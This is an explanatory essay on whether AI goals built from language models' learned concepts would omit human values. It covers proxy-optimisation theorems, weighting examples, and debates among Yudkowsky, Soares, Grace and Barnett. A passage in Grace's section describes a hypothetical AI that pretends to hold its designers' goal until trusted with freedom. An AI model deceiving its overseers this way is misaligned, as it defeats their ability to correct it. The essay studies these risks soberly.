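# Whether language models' learned human concepts leave less out of AI goals

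## The worry that an AI's goal will leave something out

In AI safety, the fragility of value is the claim that a powerful AI system pursuing a slightly wrong goal would destroy most of what people care about. The argument is that people care about so many things that anyone who tries to list them all will forget some. A system that pursues the list hard enough will then sacrifice the forgotten things wherever doing so gets it a little more of what is listed.

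The claim is older than modern language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, but these models have reopened the argument about it. A language model learns from an enormous body of human writing, which touches on nearly everything people value, instead of having its goals written out line by line. Some researchers therefore expect goals built from its concepts to omit very little. Others answer that a system can know about a value and still not act on it. Both sides are talking about features of the world that people care about and that can be present to a greater or lesser degree, such as health, novelty or freedom. These features can be called attributes.

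### Yudkowsky's example of boredom

The best-known statement of the worry is *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky imagined a mind that shares every human value except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It ranks experiences by joy, affection, beauty and whatever else people enjoy, and one experience ranks highest. A person would tire of that experience and look for another. For this mind, the thousandth repetition is worth as much as the first and any change is worth less, so it repeats that one experience forever.

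The essay also describes two related cases. In the first, a mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not actually doing either, so it ends up having these feelings without discovering anything or helping anyone. In the second, a mind values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether the second case is possible.

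Yudkowsky argued that an AI would have no particular reason to share the human desire for novelty for its own sake. A natural objection is that boredom is useful, so any intelligent mind would have it. His answer draws on a standard problem in AI, the choice between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should try enough of them to learn which pays best and then stay with that one. This useful kind of curiosity ends when exploring is no longer worthwhile. Humans want novelty even then, which Yudkowsky attributed to an accident of evolution that turned a useful habit into an unconditional desire.

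Yudkowsky's claim in the essay is narrower than its reputation suggests. He held that more than one omission would be ruinous by itself, but not that every omission would be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reports a point by the researcher Katja Grace that losing boredom, or consciousness, is a rather specific way for a goal to be "slightly different" from the human one. Each example removes an entire attribute. Carlsmith also quotes a broader claim of Yudkowsky's, that random small changes to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would make the value of the result fall rapidly. The boredom example gives that broader claim little support, because a mind that wanted somewhat less novelty than people do might produce a future that was slightly monotonous but far from worthless.

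Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later called the endless best day implausible in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers skilled enough to instil every value except novelty could almost surely stop the system from acting before they had finished. They keep the example because it shows that a system with many human-like wants can still cause a catastrophe if it lacks one crucial want and can get exactly what it wants without human help.

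### Russell's remark about unconstrained variables

An AI pursuing a goal will often change attributes that the goal leaves out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment for the website Edge. If a system can affect *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, Russell wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. Russell likened this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

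The mechanism is competition for resources. The article *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a system that has a fixed amount of material and must produce as many smiling faces as it can. The objective doesn't mention size, but material used to make one face larger can't be used to make another, so the best solution has the smallest faces possible. The highest-scoring solutions tend to lie at the edge of what is possible, where the ordinary meaning of "smiling face" no longer applies, so the problem doesn't depend on the system happening to misread an ambiguous instruction.

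Russell's "often" is an important qualification because, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out, his remark is not obviously true of every objective. It is likely to hold where maximising pushes the *k* variables to values that nobody meets in ordinary life, but it might not hold for a system that only has to keep those variables at plausible levels. An omitted attribute can also be safe because it helps achieve the objective. For example, a bakery that cares only about sales still has a reason to make its bread taste good. Russell's remark therefore describes a tendency, which later authors proved under stated assumptions.

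How far the tendency goes depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a process searches for options that score higher on its goal. For example, exam results are a proxy for learning, a score that schools pursue in place of the learning parents want. Among ordinary ways of running a school, better teaching goes with better results, so the proxy works well. But a school willing to try anything will eventually find leaked exam papers, which raise results without teaching anything. Carlsmith similarly argues that two goals can match closely over a restricted set of options and stop matching when the search covers a much larger one. Carlsmith adds that this far from proves that every goal must be exactly right, since somebody would still have to explain when and why the goals stop matching.

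Russell went on to build a research programme on the problem. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he uses the term "standard model" for the long-standing practice of building machines to optimise a fixed, known objective. He argues that this practice becomes untenable as AI moves into the real world, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes a new model in which the machine is uncertain about the true objective.

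### Complexity is a different claim from fragility

Writers often conflate the fragility of value with the complexity of value, the claim that what people care about has no short description. The article *Complexity of value* illustrates the second claim with the desire to survive. This desire explains a vast number of human actions, but human life as a whole can't be reduced to it, because people want many things for their own sake that do not reduce to one another.

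Soares separated the claims of complexity and fragility in the discussion beneath the post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Complexity is compatible with an AI learning what people value, but it suggests that the AI will also learn many similar concepts, such as what people think they want, or what their choices reveal about them when they act on impulses they would disown. Someone who wants to build a goal out of one of these concepts then has trouble pointing to the right one. Fragility is the claim that if a superintelligence optimises a concept even slightly different from the right one, most of the value of the future is lost.

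Either claim could be true without the other. If value were complex but robust, people would often pick a concept close to the right one and still be happy with the result. If it were simple but fragile, the right concept would be easy to find, but an error would still be ruinous. The pessimistic argument requires value to be fragile, and it also requires complexity or some other reason to expect people to pick the wrong concept.

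Soares also conceded that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A concept that would take volumes to define from scratch might take only a few words in a system, such as a language model, that has already learned a great deal about people, much as "chess" is a short word to anyone who knows the game. Value could therefore be complex in the abstract but simple relative to everything an AI has seen, and its complexity would then not be a great obstacle. Soares did not expect this, and doubted there was yet much evidence that language models' concepts were compact or correct.

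Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's goal could refer to human beings and what they are trying to do, leaving the system to work out the details. People would then not have to identify every human desire and fix its importance for all time, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider hopeless. They think people could create such a goal in principle, but they see no realistic prospect of doing so with current training methods.

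### How a language model acquires concepts and behaviour

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Developers don't program in a concept of grief, but a model will predict letters of condolence better if it internally represents who has died and what the writer has lost.

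Pretraining produces a system that continues any text, whether cruel or kind. Post-training shapes this system into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model is one kind of learned scorer, a trained model that rates outputs or outcomes. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that get high scores. Developers add other signals, such as written principles or automatic tests of whether a program runs. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk by a Berkeley researcher, recounts that researchers used to define the reward by hand and treat it as perfect, then began to learn it from human feedback, first for robots and later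 for language models.

Three easily confused terms describe the result. A model *represents* an attribute if its internal states track the attribute well enough for the model to recognise, predict or reason about it. A system has a *goal*, in the loose sense used here, if its choices reliably steer towards certain outcomes even when circumstances change. The *weight* of an attribute is how much it counts when the system chooses between options.

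An AI can represent a concept accurately and still give it too little weight in its goal to change what it chooses. Suppose a holiday planner rates each trip by adding pleasure to *w* times novelty, where *w* is the weight on novelty. Ten days on the world's best beach get 10 for pleasure and 0 for novelty, while a tour of several towns gets 8 for pleasure and 9 for novelty. The beach therefore scores 10 and the tour scores 8 + 9*w*, so the planner picks the tour only if *w* is greater than 2/9, or about 0.22. With a weight of zero it picks the beach. With a weight of 0.1 it still picks the beach, even though novelty is now part of its goal. The planner has an accurate novelty score for each trip in all these cases. Similarly, swindlers may understand their victims' hopes better than the victims' families do, but give those hopes little or no weight.

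One contributor to the discussion *Fragility of value vs LLMs* describes the gap as the difference between understanding a value and having it. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a system that has some human values from one that has all of them at a low weight. The second system might act on human concerns once it had as much as it wanted of everything else, but the first may never do so. A goal can also go wrong if the concept itself is defined incorrectly. A system that gives real weight to "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction, or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

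### Which values a model would have to learn

"Human values" can mean either stated values or values on reflection. Stated values are what people say they value now, in conversation, surveys or print. Values on reflection are what the same people would endorse after learning and thinking much more. Yudkowsky calls an ambitious version of the latter "coherent extrapolated volition".

A model can learn people's stated values by predicting what they say, but the values they would hold after reflection are harder to learn, because much of that reflection has not happened and so appears in no text. A language model trained on the writings of 1700 would have learned that many respectable people accepted slavery. Its training text would also have included some of the ideas that later turned people against slavery, but somebody would still have had to work out the argument from them. Yudkowsky and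 Soares include a modern version among their possible near misses, in which an AI governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however badly those values come to suit people.

Reflection may also lead different people to different values. Carlsmith reports having friends who would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that have no contact with reality. Yudkowsky offered these same futures as examples of lost value. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that the two sides would agree after more thought. If that hypothesis is false, what counts as "leaving nothing out" depends on whose reflection sets the standard. A survey that finds a model in close agreement with the public is evidence about the values people state, but much weaker evidence about the values they would hold after reflection.

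### The four links in the optimist's case

An optimist might argue that because a model learned from human text, its goal leaves out little that matters. This argument holds only if four things are true.

During training, the model must learn a representation of each attribute that people care about, and each representation must be good enough to guide decisions, including in situations that no writer has described.

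Those concepts then have to enter the system's goals. Matthew Barnett, who makes part of the optimistic case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, grants that an adequate function for judging outcomes would not by itself get an AI to care about maximising it. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they think this helps little.

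Each attribute also needs enough weight. The holiday planner's goal included the right concept of novelty but gave it a weight of only 0.1, so the planner booked ten days on the same beach.

Finally, the concepts have to stay accurate when a system optimises for them. A model's concept of a smiling face may match the human one on every photograph ever taken but misclassify the tiny faces that an intensive search would find. This matters more the harder the system searches, so a concept that is good enough for an assistant drafting letters could be much too imprecise for a system powerful enough to reshape the world.

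## What optimisation does to an omitted or underweighted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's informal remark about unconstrained variables into a mathematical model and proved two theorems about the attributes that a goal leaves out.

### The model and its first theorem

A person in the model cares about *L* attributes, so a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers. Raising one attribute while the others stay the same increases both the person's utility and the cost of the state. Only states whose cost is within a fixed limit are possible, so the person can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

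The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot pursues a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* < *L*, and rises with each of those *J*. It changes the world continuously, always stays within the cost limit, and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot optimises, so their theorems cover any method that meets these conditions.

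Theorem 1 is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose the robot settles in a state where one omitted attribute, say beauty, is above its floor. Lowering beauty slightly reduces the state's cost, because cost rises with every attribute. The robot can then raise an attribute that its goal includes, say happiness, without exceeding the original cost. The proxy doesn't depend on beauty and rises with happiness, so the new state scores higher than the old one. So the old state didn't have the highest score, and the robot would not have settled there.

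The theorem doesn't imply that the final state is bad. People might be quite comfortable with an attribute at its floor, or they might care about it so little that giving it up is worthwhile.

### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses which content to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the squares of the four attributes' values can add up to at most 100. Because the values are squared, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

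The best outcome is 5 of each attribute, since 4 × 5² = 100, which gives a total of 20. A robot that maximises revenue plus engagement raises each of them to the square root of 50, about 7.07, and leaves diversity and well-being at their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is about 14.1. Leaving out half of the attributes therefore reduces the total by about 30 per cent, which is a serious loss but far from a complete one.

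Rewarding three of the four attributes would give a total of 17.3. More generally, under this kind of constraint, a robot rewarded for *J* of *L* attributes achieves the square root of *J*/*L* times the best total, so rewarding 99 attributes out of 100 would achieve 99.5 per cent of it. If the world were like this example, an optimist who expected a goal to omit very little would be right to expect very little harm.

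Much of the loss also comes at the very end of the optimisation. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the robot raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. It is back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two fall to 1, so a robot that stopped there would leave the designers no worse off than when they started. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, is then 14, within 1 per cent of its maximum of 14.14. Gaining that last 1 per cent lowers the total to 14.1.

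### When the loss has no limit

The floor of zero limits what the recommender can lose. Theorem 2 identifies the circumstances in which an omission can make things arbitrarily bad. It relies on compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states within the cost limit and at least that good is closed and bounded. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

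Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if compactness holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility down to any given level or below, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. They also prove that if compactness fails, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

The main step of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among all the possible states that are good enough, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can increase its score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising an included one. No good-enough state scores that high, so the new state isn't good enough.

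The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Utility is happiness plus beauty, and 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty can be at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total utility of 6.64. If beauty cannot fall below zero, a robot that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, for a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −100, the robot takes it all the way down to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the total falls to about −96.

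Compactness holds in Neth's example because each further unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the last, while a unit of beauty matters just as much to people however little of it is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more general condition, which is roughly that the utility people get from putting slightly more resources into an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows. They present the recommender as another instance of Theorem 2, but its cost function squares each attribute, so cost rises with an attribute only above zero. The example therefore needs the floor of zero, which prevents the loss from being unlimited.

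Neth also describes a case where an omission does no harm. Happiness and beauty add up to at most 5, and utility is happiness plus twice beauty. A robot that maximises beauty alone drives happiness to its floor, as Theorem 1 implies, but people would want this because every unit moved from happiness to beauty raises utility, so a lower floor gives a better outcome.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

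Both theorems assume that every attribute competes for the same resources. The bakery that can't sell bad bread violates this assumption, because it can't raise sales by making the bread worse. The theorems also assume that the proxy always rewards more of what it includes, and that the goal never changes.

The results also assume that the robot optimises fully. Neth points out that they concern the long run and imply nothing about how soon the harm arrives. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter issue that summarised the paper doubts that a system maximising expected utility in the real world is a good model of what AI systems are like by default. If real systems optimise much less thoroughly, they may remain at the stage where the recommender's total was still rising.

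Neth has two further objections to compactness. Compactness alone doesn't show that optimisation will make things worse, since that depends on how low the floors are. It also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though people can be harmed when such a limit exists.

Neth's replacement, called Actual Balance, is a condition on the present world. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Theorem 1 then implies that a robot that settles at its maximum must leave people worse off than they are now. In the first happiness and beauty example, with floors of zero, the condition holds if the world starts with 3 of each, because the total falls from 6 to 4.25. It doesn't hold if the world starts with 2 of each, because the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so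 the same omission leaves this poorer world slightly better off.

I think Actual Balance is a better foundation for the worry than compactness, because it replaces an abstract claim about infinity with a question people can argue about, namely whether any amount of the included attributes could make up for losing the omitted one.

### Two remedies

One of the two solutions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that its goal omits. Then, if the proxy measures people's utility with those attributes fixed at their present values, any increase in the proxy is also an increase in utility.

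The other remedy is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals, each time rewarding whichever *J* attributes would currently add the most utility for a small amount of extra resources. In the recommender these are the scarcest attributes, so the designers would reward revenue and engagement only while both remained scarcer than diversity and well-being. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their revisions. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

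Neth objects that these remedies require knowledge people don't have. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, so they would struggle to hold the unmeasured attributes constant or to tell which attribute matters most at the moment. Neth more modestly suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and building a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, although some harms take a long time to appear.

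### Attributes that count for too little

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to goals that leave out an attribute. An AI goal that draws on a language model's concepts may be more likely to weight attributes wrongly than to leave one out.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied goals whose score rises with every attribute people care about. A state is efficient if nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. They proved that for every efficient state, however little people like it, some goal of this kind ranks that state above all others. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some goals that reward both still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

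The result shows that such goals exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Including every attribute also helps, because the system will end up at an efficient state and so won't sacrifice one attribute unless another gains. If people would find every efficient state tolerable, no goal of this kind can lead to an intolerable state.

A hypothetical example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose an AI divides a budget of 100 among four attributes, and each unit of money buys one unit of an attribute. The true value of the result is the geometric mean of the four amounts (the fourth root of their product), so it is zero if any amount is zero.

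The AI maximises a score, which is the sum of each attribute's weight times the logarithm of its amount. Spending a little more money on an attribute with weight *w* and amount *x* raises the score at a rate of *w*/*x*. The AI moves money towards whichever attribute has the highest rate until all the rates are equal, so it spends in proportion to the weights. The last row of the table uses a linear score instead, the sum of each attribute's weight times its amount.

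| Goal | Weights | Spending | Value as geometric mean | Value as simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 30, 30, 30, 10 | 22.8 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 33, 33, 33, 1 | 13.8 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Linear | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100 |

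With the logarithmic goal, cutting one weight from 0.25 to 0.1 loses only 9 per cent of the value, and cutting it to 0.01 loses 45 per cent. The AI never abandons an attribute that has any weight, because the rate *w*/*x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. With more attributes, a single low weight matters less. If there were 100 attributes and the goal gave one of them a hundredth of its proper weight, the result would have 96 per cent of the best possible value, though a weight of zero would still reduce it to nothing.

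The linear goal includes every attribute, with weights within 0.01 of the correct ones, but optimising it produces a worthless outcome. Each unit spent on the first attribute adds 0.26 to the score, however much of that attribute there already is. A unit spent on any other attribute adds at most 0.25, so the whole budget goes to the first. As the last column shows, this choice would lose nothing if true value were a simple sum.

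So even a goal that leaves nothing out can do harm, depending on how it weights attributes and whether they can substitute for one another, both in the goal and in what people value.

The effect also depends on the available trade-offs. In the recommender example, where each further unit of an attribute means giving up more of the others, a robot with the same linear goal and the same slightly wrong weights chooses almost equal amounts and achieves a total of 19.99 out of 20. Stuart Armstrong made the general point in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) that small errors in a goal have small effects if the boundary of what is possible is rounded, but can push the outcome to one extreme if the boundary is flat.

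A goal can also give weight to something that should have none. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives a large reward for reaching its real aim and a twentieth as much for an intermediate state on the way. After reaching the real aim, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the aim again. It therefore gets a higher average reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, and never achieves what its designers wanted.

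### Whether one good thing can make up for another

Two attributes are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as tea can for coffee. They are complements if each is worth more when there is plenty of the other, as with left and right shoes. Most pairs lie in between, and the argument about fragility depends heavily on where they lie.

Armstrong's post uses the example of a robot that can earn rewards in either of two squares to explain why. The robot doesn't know which of two reward functions is right, but assigns one a slightly higher probability. If the rewards are linear, it goes to the square favoured by the more probable function and stays there. If each further turn in a square is worth even slightly less than the last, it keeps returning to both. Armstrong argues that people fear the first kind of behaviour because their own values have diminishing returns. To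 them, a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun doesn't seem as good as one with both.

The makers of the United Nations' Human Development Index faced the same choice when they combined measures of health, education and income into one number. Anand (2018) recounts in *Recasting Human Development Measures* that the index was the ordinary average of the three until 2010, when its makers switched to the geometric mean. A country that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.63 under the old formula and 0.43 under the new one. The makers explained in *What the New HDI Tells Us about Africa*, a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, that they wanted to make the three imperfect substitutes, so that a country gains more from improving whatever it has least of.

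Critics objected that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defended some complementarity, arguing that balanced development matters to both individuals and societies. The experts disagreed about how far one attribute could make up for another, even though there were only three and all were measurable.

Some writers on the long-term future think that complementarity is very strong. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that the value of the future may be the product of many factors. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* concludes from this that doing badly on any one factor is enough to lose most of the value. With ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scored 0.9 on every factor would be worth 35 per cent of the best, and one that scored 0.1 on a single factor and 1 on the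 rest would be worth 10 per cent.

These percentages depend on the choice of scale. The geometric mean of the ten factors ranks futures in the same order as their product, so an AI maximising either would choose the same future. But under the geometric mean, the future with a single score of 0.1 keeps 79 per cent of the best value instead of 10 per cent. People who agree about which futures are better can therefore disagree about whether a mistake destroys most of the value or about a fifth of it. To settle that, they would have to compare gambles, for example by asking what chance of losing everything they would accept to correct the mistake.

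If a factor falls to zero, however, both formulas give zero. Whether losing any one attribute would remove all value is a question about values, and people disagree on it. Yudkowsky's boredom example assumes that no amount of joy can make up for a complete lack of novelty, but Carlsmith's friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss seem to think that joy can.

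## The argument that learning from human text closes the gaps

Leaving an attribute out of a goal usually does far more harm than getting its weight slightly wrong. Optimists think a system trained on human examples will mostly make slight errors.

### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes this argument about Yudkowsky's boredom example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace writes that the example shows what happens when one component of a goal falls to zero, which is a strange thing to call fragility because it implies little about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, since a face with no nose doesn't look human.

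Programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace looked at portraits from a website that displays computer-generated faces and found almost none that were blatantly misshapen, although one face she had seen was neon green goo. Children who draw faces from memory do forget noses, and Grace thinks someone trying to write down human values from memory would forget boredom in the same way. She guesses that writing values down from memory seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009, and that people remembered the conclusion without revising it once machines could learn from data.

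The earlier example of an AI dividing a budget of 100 among four attributes shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose the AI has the logarithmic goal and each weight should be 0.25, but two are 10 per cent too high and two are 10 per cent too low. It spends 27.5 on each of two attributes and 22.5 on each of the others. The value of the result, measured by the geometric mean, is 24.9 instead of 25. These errors reduce the value by about half of one per cent, while omitting a single attribute would reduce it to zero.

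With the linear goal, however, errors of only 0.01 sent the whole budget to one attribute. Grace's argument therefore holds only if training produces nearly correct weights and a goal that reflects the fact that people want some of everything. A system might learn that fact from human choices too, but accurate weights don't guarantee that it will.

Grace also asks how close an AI's values would have to be to human values. People's values probably differ even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore span a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future under its control would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other people.

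She could not describe a slight error, of the kind training would leave, that would clearly be disastrous. She considers an AI with a slightly different concept of justice and another that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. She also considers an AI that sees how seldom people act, concludes that they like things as they are, and so crushes every attempt at improvement. That mistake could do enormous harm, and a system that infers values from behaviour could easily make it.

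Grace recognises that training might go badly wrong by producing a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goal its designers want until they give it enough freedom to pursue another. Its real goal could be almost anything, so the comparison with faces would no longer apply. If developers avoid creating such systems, she finds it plausible that the remaining error would be very small and would shrink with more data.

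Critics reply that the image a face detector scores highest may not look like a face at all. This is an objection to optimising a learned concept very strongly, and it doesn't refute Grace's point that concepts learned from examples rarely leave out a major feature.

### Whether a machine would get bored

Another optimistic argument is that even an AI that replaced humanity might preserve much of what people value. One writer on AI risk imagines a successor species that starts from a model trained on human culture, has humanlike rewards and keeps learning as it spreads through the universe. To compare this outcome with others, the writer assigns it an illustrative 70 per cent of the value of a future run by humans, but calls deliberately replacing humanity in this way an atrocity.

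The same writer gives a practical reason to expect boredom in machines. Language models tend to get stuck in loops, because each repetition of a word makes the next repetition more likely. An agent that works for days needs a way to break loops, both from one word to the next and over much longer periods. Human boredom may be one such mechanism, and the writer estimates a 90 per cent chance that AI successors would have some version of it.

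This makes a total absence of boredom less likely, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. He argued that useful curiosity stops when exploring no longer helps, while people want novelty even then. A mechanism that developers add to keep loops from spoiling an agent's work might not interrupt a loop that gets a perfect score. The writer accepts that people would find some kinds of machine boredom worthless.

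The writer then multiplies the chances that successors would be conscious (80 per cent), exist as separate minds (90), care about one another (99, if they want to have fun), get bored (90), avoid tampering with their own rewards (80) and keep learning (90). The product is 46 per cent, which the writer lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. The chance that none of these things survives, calculated by multiplying the chances of failure, is 0.00004 per cent.

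That last number is far too low to rely on, because multiplying the chances assumes that the failures are independent, and a single flaw in training could remove several of these qualities at once. The writer warns readers not to take the numbers literally. Even the optimistic estimate gives only a one-in-three chance of successors that people would recognise as valuable, and the 70 per cent figure applies only if that happens.

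### GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes

Matthew Barnett's 2023 argument concerns a more modest ability. He divides the problem of building a safe AI into two tasks: producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, and making an AI maximise that function. Barnett argues that MIRI researchers used to present both as hard, and that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, showed the first to be easier than they had suggested.

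GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when their words could be taken another way. Barnett concluded that it was probably on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He was claiming more than that GPT-4 understood human values, since an AI that understands them might still lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gave its judgements when people asked, so a developer could in principle use them to score another system's plans. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

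Barnett chose the standard of an ordinary person partly because of Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. A device could grant this wish literally without keeping her alive. Yudkowsky argued that people value her life, her health and many other things, and that a description of all the judgements they would make would be long but finite. Barnett points out that an ordinary person's brain already makes these judgements, so a machine that could make them equally well would have what the wish left out.

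Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares described Mickey Mouse ordering a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room, and Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like this. He concluded that the complexity of value is a good reason to have machines learn values instead of programming them by hand, but is little evidence of how hard the rest of the problem is.

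### The reply that an AI can know and not care

Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people value. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping the AI's preferences. He argued that complexity matters because a complicated target is harder to get into those preferences than a simple one.

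He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but smoother ones would not make it work.

Barnett answered that he had never accused them of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He was arguing that developers could now get a machine to judge outcomes explicitly. He accepted another participant's summary that if value is complex, you might expect to need a very long description of it, but a program can now contain the short instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good.

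A critic of Barnett's argument objected that a program could also contain an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers. That instruction is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger would lack context and answer too slowly, whereas a language model built into the system could follow its reasoning and give an opinion at every step. This advantage lasts only while the model can understand the plans it is judging.

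Soares disputed using an ordinary person's moral judgement as the standard. He gave the example of needing to take a woman in labour to hospital when your car has a flat tyre. He argued that knowing you should call the emergency services doesn't tell you what would still be good if a superintelligence optimised for it. Barnett thought this understated GPT-4's grasp of morality, and asked Soares to name some moral reflection that people could do but models still couldn't do by 2028.

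Soares replied that ordinary people could not directly say what a superintelligence should optimise either. Careful people might do it indirectly, by telling the AI to work out what they would want after reflection. He predicted that the next models, if trained only on text from before 1990, would not come up with this indirect approach when asked what superintelligent machines should do. The cut-off is meant to prevent models from repeating the idea from later writing. Soares admitted that the test mostly measures original thinking, which is only loosely related to the ability he cared about.

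He had a more direct worry about using a model in place of people. A superintelligence might consult a language model's imitation of a person to find out what people would want after long reflection. If the imitation reasons slightly differently from a real person, each step builds on the errors of the last, and the imitation can end up wanting something very different. This could happen even if the model matched people on every ethical question they can answer today.

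Soares also wrote that choosing what to optimise was less than a fifth of the problem. So even if Barnett was right about that part, Soares would have become only somewhat more hopeful.

### Hibbard and the smiling faces

The written record behind the argument over what MIRI expected goes back many years, to Yudkowsky's criticism of a plan to learn values from people. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines that love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned permanently into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were not.

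Yudkowsky used this as an example of a failed idea in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether a superintelligence with such a goal would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

They continued the argument by email. Yudkowsky (2006), in the thread *Two draft papers*, agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, but he worried about whether it would *classify* them as its designers wished. He had illustrated the danger with a story, which may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. He argued that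 a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photographs.

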